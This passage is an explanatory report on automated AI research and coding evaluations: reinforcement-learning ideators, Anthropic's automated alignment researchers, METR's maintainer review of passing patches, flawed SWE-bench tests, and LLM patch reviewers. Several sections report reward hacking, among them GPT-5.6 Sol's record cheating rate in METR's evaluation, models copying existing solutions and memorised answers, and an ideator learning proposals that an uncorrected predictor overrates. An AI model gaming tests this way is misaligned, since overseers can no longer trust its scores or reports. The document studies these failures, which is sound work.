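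Several of the ideas with new code also used these settings, which makes their scores hard to interpret. One idea gave the model a "mathematical working memory" by collecting formulas from its earlier answers and adding them to later questions. It scored 58.0%, ten points above the baseline, but it also used the simpler training method and a new learning rate. Since changing the settings alone could raise the score to 69.4%, the memory may have contributed nothing or lowered the score. Checking this would require another run with the same settings and no memory.

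In pre-training, the winning idea from Claude Opus 4.5 did need new code. It combined wider layers, extra connections between layers and an average of the model's weights over time with many tuned settings. The best of the single-change ideas the team lists lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.239, about a seventh of the winner's improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining small changes and tuning them, which a reviewer of any one proposal could not have foreseen.

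### Why did reinforcement learning raise only the average?

The team also used the scores to train an ideator, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. Each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. The executor ran them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An idea that failed to run scored 0.

The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training. The best score in each round went up and down but did not improve overall.

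The average can rise without any better ideas, because

average score = share of ideas that run × average score of those that run.

If every idea that ran only matched the post-training baseline of 0.480, increasing the share of ideas that ran from 53% to 71% would raise the average score from 0.253 to 0.343. In pre-training, where the baseline scores 1 / 3.255 = 0.307, an increase from 63% to 80% would be enough to explain the rise there. The real mix of causes may differ, but the model did learn to propose ideas that were easy to run. By the end of pre-training, 119 of its 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start.

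The model also reasoned less and less before proposing an idea. The team found that ideas with long reasoning ran less often, probably because they were more complicated. An invented example shows why training would discourage them. A bold kind of idea runs 30% of the time and then scores 0.60, while a safe kind always runs and scores 0.49. The bold kind averages

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18,

so training shifts the model towards the safe kind, even though only the bold kind can produce a score of 0.60. A search doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because it can keep one success and ignore the failures around it.

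The team tried showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition. None of these clearly helped, and the team stopped the trials early.

### Training on predicted results

Running every idea is also expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate the cost of reinforcement learning on a somewhat larger pre-training task. With 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals for each, the executor would have to run

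100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals.

At 45 GPU-hours each, that comes to 1,152,000 GPU-hours, or more than $16 million.

Their October 2026 paper replaces most of these runs with predictions. GPT-6 Sol uses the results of 100 real experiments to predict how much each new proposal would improve on a reference model. These predictions are the reward for training a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. Three times during training, the team runs some of the proposals the predictor rates highest and adds the results to its records. The whole process uses 200 real runs.

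The team tested the trained model by running its proposals on tasks the model hadn't seen in training. The table shows the results for ordinary language models, which write one token after another. The gain is the reduction in error, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 real results | 4.04 | 40.8% |
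| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 real results | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predictions | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The trained model's average gain was almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol with 300 results. But it had the better average in only 31 of 60 test situations, so its lead comes from very large gains in some of them. It was also the more likely of the two to make things worse.

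The method produced its data for $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 cost of running 300 experiments and showing the results to a model. Reinforcement learning brought the method's total cost to $56,100, which removes most of that saving. The method saves far more compared with running every proposal, which the team estimated would cost $16 million but didn't try.

The main risk is that the ideator learns to make proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues tested this by training another ideator with a predictor that never received new results. This predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing.

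For example, the predictor estimated that one change to how a model called NanoChat learns would raise the reward by 0.7 to 1.25 on the team's scale, but the change lowered it by 1.46. Training the ideator on the uncorrected predictions raised this change's share of its NanoChat proposals from 30% to 79%. When the predictor received the real result, the share fell to 8%.

With regular corrections, the predictor's accuracy stayed above 60%. Running the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.06, compared with 10.84 for running the same number chosen at random. Training will make the highest-rated proposals more common, so errors in their ratings do the most damage.

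### Twenty-eight researchers against an AI that can try again

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which compares methods developed by its AI agents with ideas from human researchers. The study later appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Alignment failures are ways in which a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they believe. For each of the ten failures studied, the task is to train a small open model to do better on three to five benchmarks.

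A team of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and its teammates' results, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. Then it would try again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

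share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The study's team then implemented each idea and ran it three times.

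The best AI method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. They add that the AI's score is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers.

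The number of attempts alone could explain the clean sweep. Suppose that AI and human methods were equally good on average and varied by the same amount. With 150 AI methods and about four human ideas per failure, the best method would come from the AI

150 / 154 = 97%

of the time, and the AI would win all seven comparisons about 83% of the time. The agents also learned from each attempt, which this calculation ignores.

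The scoring rule also put single attempts at a disadvantage. An idea that closed 60% and 50% of the gap on two benchmarks but made a third slightly worse would score zero. An agent could see this and fix it, but a researcher could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model kept its general abilities.

For deception, the size of the AI agents' advantage depends on whether their best methods are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic's summary reports that the best method from each of several AI runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all six human ideas averaged 20%. The summary also describes the AI's best method as 20% better than the best human proposal. That would mean the best human idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether "20%" means per cent or percentage points and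 which AI run it refers to.

The best human idea and the best AI method for deception were much alike. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally, using its own honest answers as examples. The AI's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. Somebody can arrive at this kind of refinement by running a method, seeing where it fails and running it again.

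To compare the ideas more fairly, the team gave human and AI ideas the same chance to improve. They started 30 new AI runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the variety disappeared after about 20 methods. The starting idea seems to matter little when agents can run and revise so many methods.

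Selecting ideas for novelty had mixed results. In two extra runs, agents could test only methods that an LLM judge considered surprising. The winning methods matched or beat those from the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, where another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure being tested, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The best AI methods held up on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on larger models. This apparently depended on the agents having several benchmarks to improve on at once. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but widened it by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% on a third. The methods also made the trained models worse at following detailed instructions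 on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods still passed the ability check because it could detect only larger drops.

### How far do the conclusions from 2024 still hold?

The Stanford studies tested ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that was not given the results of its ideas. The Anthropic study shows that the Stanford results do not reliably predict what a 2026 system can do when it can run and revise its ideas on a problem with good benchmarks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on another such problem, training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

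But unlike the Stanford study, these experiments didn't have experts score the AI and human proposals before running them, so the results can't show whether the ideation-execution gap has shrunk. They also gave the AI agents dozens of attempts, while the Stanford study gave each idea one.

Untested ideas still often fail. In the January 2026 search, the ideas with new code averaged below the baseline for all three models on both tasks. When Lin and colleagues ran proposals for ordinary language models, more than half of those that GPT-6 Sol wrote without past results to learn from made the language model worse. These systems succeed largely because they can run many bad ideas and discard them, so their success is no reason to trust a judge that only reads the proposals.

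Running research ideas automatically requires a score that a computer can calculate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such score and are hard for people to check. Automated research on those parts could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

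## When does passing the tests mislead as well?

Tests check only what the people or models who wrote them chose to check, but most studies of LLM judges treat test results as the right answers. In a study published in March 2026, maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected more than half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

### Would the project accept the patch?

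METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who had written each patch, they said whether they would merge it (add it to the project) or ask for changes. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches.

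Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

These two gaps are enough to work out how the passing patches did. If T is the average test score and M is the average merge rate, then

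T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2,

which gives a T of about 58% and an M of about 23%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. After the adjustment, the figure for AI patches rises to 58%. METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would fail review, even after the adjustment, rounds up from 42%.

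The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's margin of error doesn't account for the uncertainty from such a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had a single maintainer, that figure may partly reflect one strict reviewer.

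### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. METR reports that the reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the tests, but the maintainers rejected them for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in this respect.

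An engineer interviewed for LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) noted that the maintainers rarely rejected patches for damaging other code, and that good style is partly a matter of opinion. The human patches support his second point. The maintainers rejected a third of them, yet on average rated them 90% of the way to acceptable. But opinion doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when METR gave credit for every passing patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were only about half of their test scores.

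The models also had one attempt at each patch, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

### Tests that accept wrong code

A test can catch a fault only if it runs the faulty code on an input that exposes it. Wang, Pradel and Liu rechecked passing patches from three coding systems to see how many faults the SWE-bench Verified tests miss (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025).

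The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the team ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. The team then had an LLM write new tests designed to give different results for the AI patch and the human fix. The results differed for 29.6% of the passing patches.

A patch can differ from the human fix and still be right, so the team examined 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. Counting those patches as correct had raised the systems' scores by about six points.

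One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates, but with a certain setting turned off, it also rejected ordinary points. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The AI patch skipped that check whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points worked again and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates too.

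The 11% figure is far below the 61% of passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected, which suggests that they rejected most of those patches for reasons other than hidden bugs. However, the two studies used different systems, and Wang and colleagues counted only errors they were sure of.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite fault. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138.

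In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a code checker, load a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a solution that works but uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

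OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A problem whose tests reject correct code is likely to end up in such a group, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall share would be

0.594 × 138 / 500 = 16.4%.

Even this minimum is higher than an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of problems were flawed. Auditing problems that a model failed is also a poor way to find weak tests, because a model would usually pass a problem whose tests accept almost anything.

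METR found little sign that tests reject valid patches. Its maintainers reviewed test-failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one. But with so few issues, the true share with a valid patch could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the issues at random.

A model can pass an unfair test because it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included information about that setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

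Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth.

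The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%. At least 8 to 14 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task if it guesses an unstated requirement, if it remembers the answer, or if the tests are too weak.

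The engineers also named weak tests as the main problem more often than the AI agents did, in 9.4% of all tasks compared with 4.1%.

The two kinds of fault can hide each other in a benchmark score. Suppose that 60% of a model's patches are correct, and that the tests reject 10% of the correct patches and accept 15% of the wrong ones. The score is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 60%,

which is exactly right, even though the tests gave the wrong verdict on 12% of the patches. That may not matter to someone who only wants the average. It does matter for best-of-N selection and training, which use the verdict on each patch.

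### High scores without the work

A weak test can accept an honest mistake, but in reward hacking, a model gets its score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. This can happen without intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. More tests of the same kind may not help, since the same shortcut may pass them too.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions there too, instead of solving the tasks.

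Reward hacking can make a measurement almost meaningless, as happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Its time horizon depends on how those attempts count:

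| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

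An invented example shows why none of these rules gives the right answer. A model tries ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Both are extremes, because the model might have solved some of those five tasks without cheating. Leaving out the five tasks gives 2 out of 5, or 40%, which is correct only if the model would have done equally well on them without cheating. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

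METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Even without cheating, the time horizon also depends on how success is judged. In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

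### Experiments that ran and papers that failed

In research, a successful run is even weaker evidence, because the code can work and the numbers can be accurate while the experiment fails to answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables of data was built to handle.

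The team gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agent's persona paper scored 2, and its other paper scored 1.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the experiment had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

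The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the human authors' early approaches. But the agents dropped the ambitious ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. In the study of data tables, the agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The failed experiments were real results, but they were far too little evidence for that conclusion, which the reviewer called "a huge leap."

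Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Better protection against cheating would therefore not have fixed the problems in these papers.

The study is small. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and are coauthors of the evaluation. This could have made them harsher, but probably not so much that a paper they scored 1 or 2 would otherwise have been accepted. A second run on the data-table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems.

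The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did much worse than the agents that outscored human researchers on alignment failures in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's agents had benchmark scores to improve, whereas those in the Kirgis study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

The agents had LLM reviewers, which identified many of the faults. One wrote that failing with six hand-designed measures doesn't show that no measure would work. This was also the human reviewer's main objection. But the LLM reviewers listed such faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, although it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good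 one.

### Does an LLM review help once the tests have passed?

Reading code as well as running it helps a verifier choose among candidates, but some of those candidates fail the tests. Telling good patches from bad by reading is harder when every patch has already passed. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reading adds in this case at Google, where an AI system writes patches for bugs in the company's own code.

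An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a description of what a correct fix should do. It then read the patch and the results of any tests the repair system had run, and gave a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score. The team compared accepting every "yes" with accepting only the highest-scoring quarter or tenth of patches. The table shows the average success rate of the accepted patches.

| Type of bug | No LLM review | Every "yes" | Top quarter | Top tenth |
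|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by people (174 bugs) | 14% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| Crashes from missing values (198 bugs) | 38% | Little change | 46% | 62% |

A patch for a bug that people had reported counted as successful if it passed a test that neither the repair system nor the reviewer had seen. A person judged the patches for crashes. All the patches had already passed the available build and regression tests, so those tests alone were a weak guide to whether a patch was successful.

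The reviewer's plain verdict was of little use, but its confidence score was useful. However, on the bugs that people reported, accepting only the top tenth of patches by score discarded at least half of the working ones. The rates also cover only bugs with at least one surviving patch, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the easier bugs rather than from picking the better patch for each bug. Either way, developers have fewer bad patches to read, but the figures don't show how well the reviewer compares two patches for the same bug.

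The error rates Shen and colleagues found for Django patches imply a similarly modest gain. Of the patches that passed the original tests, 39% were correct by the stricter standard, compared with about half of those the LLM reviewers accepted. The reviewers could also run code, so they might have done worse by reading alone.

Cambronero and colleagues also studied 50 bugs, such as memory errors, that automatic tools had found. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it, and passing that test is much stronger evidence of a fix than passing a regression test. Yet people who compared the passing patches with the official fixes judged only 50% acceptable. Keeping only the tenth of patches with the highest confidence scores raised this to 62%, or to 65% when the LLM read the repair system's full record instead of writing a description first.

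The largest group in this set was data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. For these bugs, the LLM review made the results slightly worse. The team suspects that many patches added a lock, which makes one part wait for the other. A lock removes the race, so the patch passes both the test and the LLM review, but a Google developer might still reject it because it makes too much of the program wait.

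Across all 50 bugs, a developer who looked at four passing patches had a 74% chance of finding an acceptable one, which was better than the LLM review achieved.
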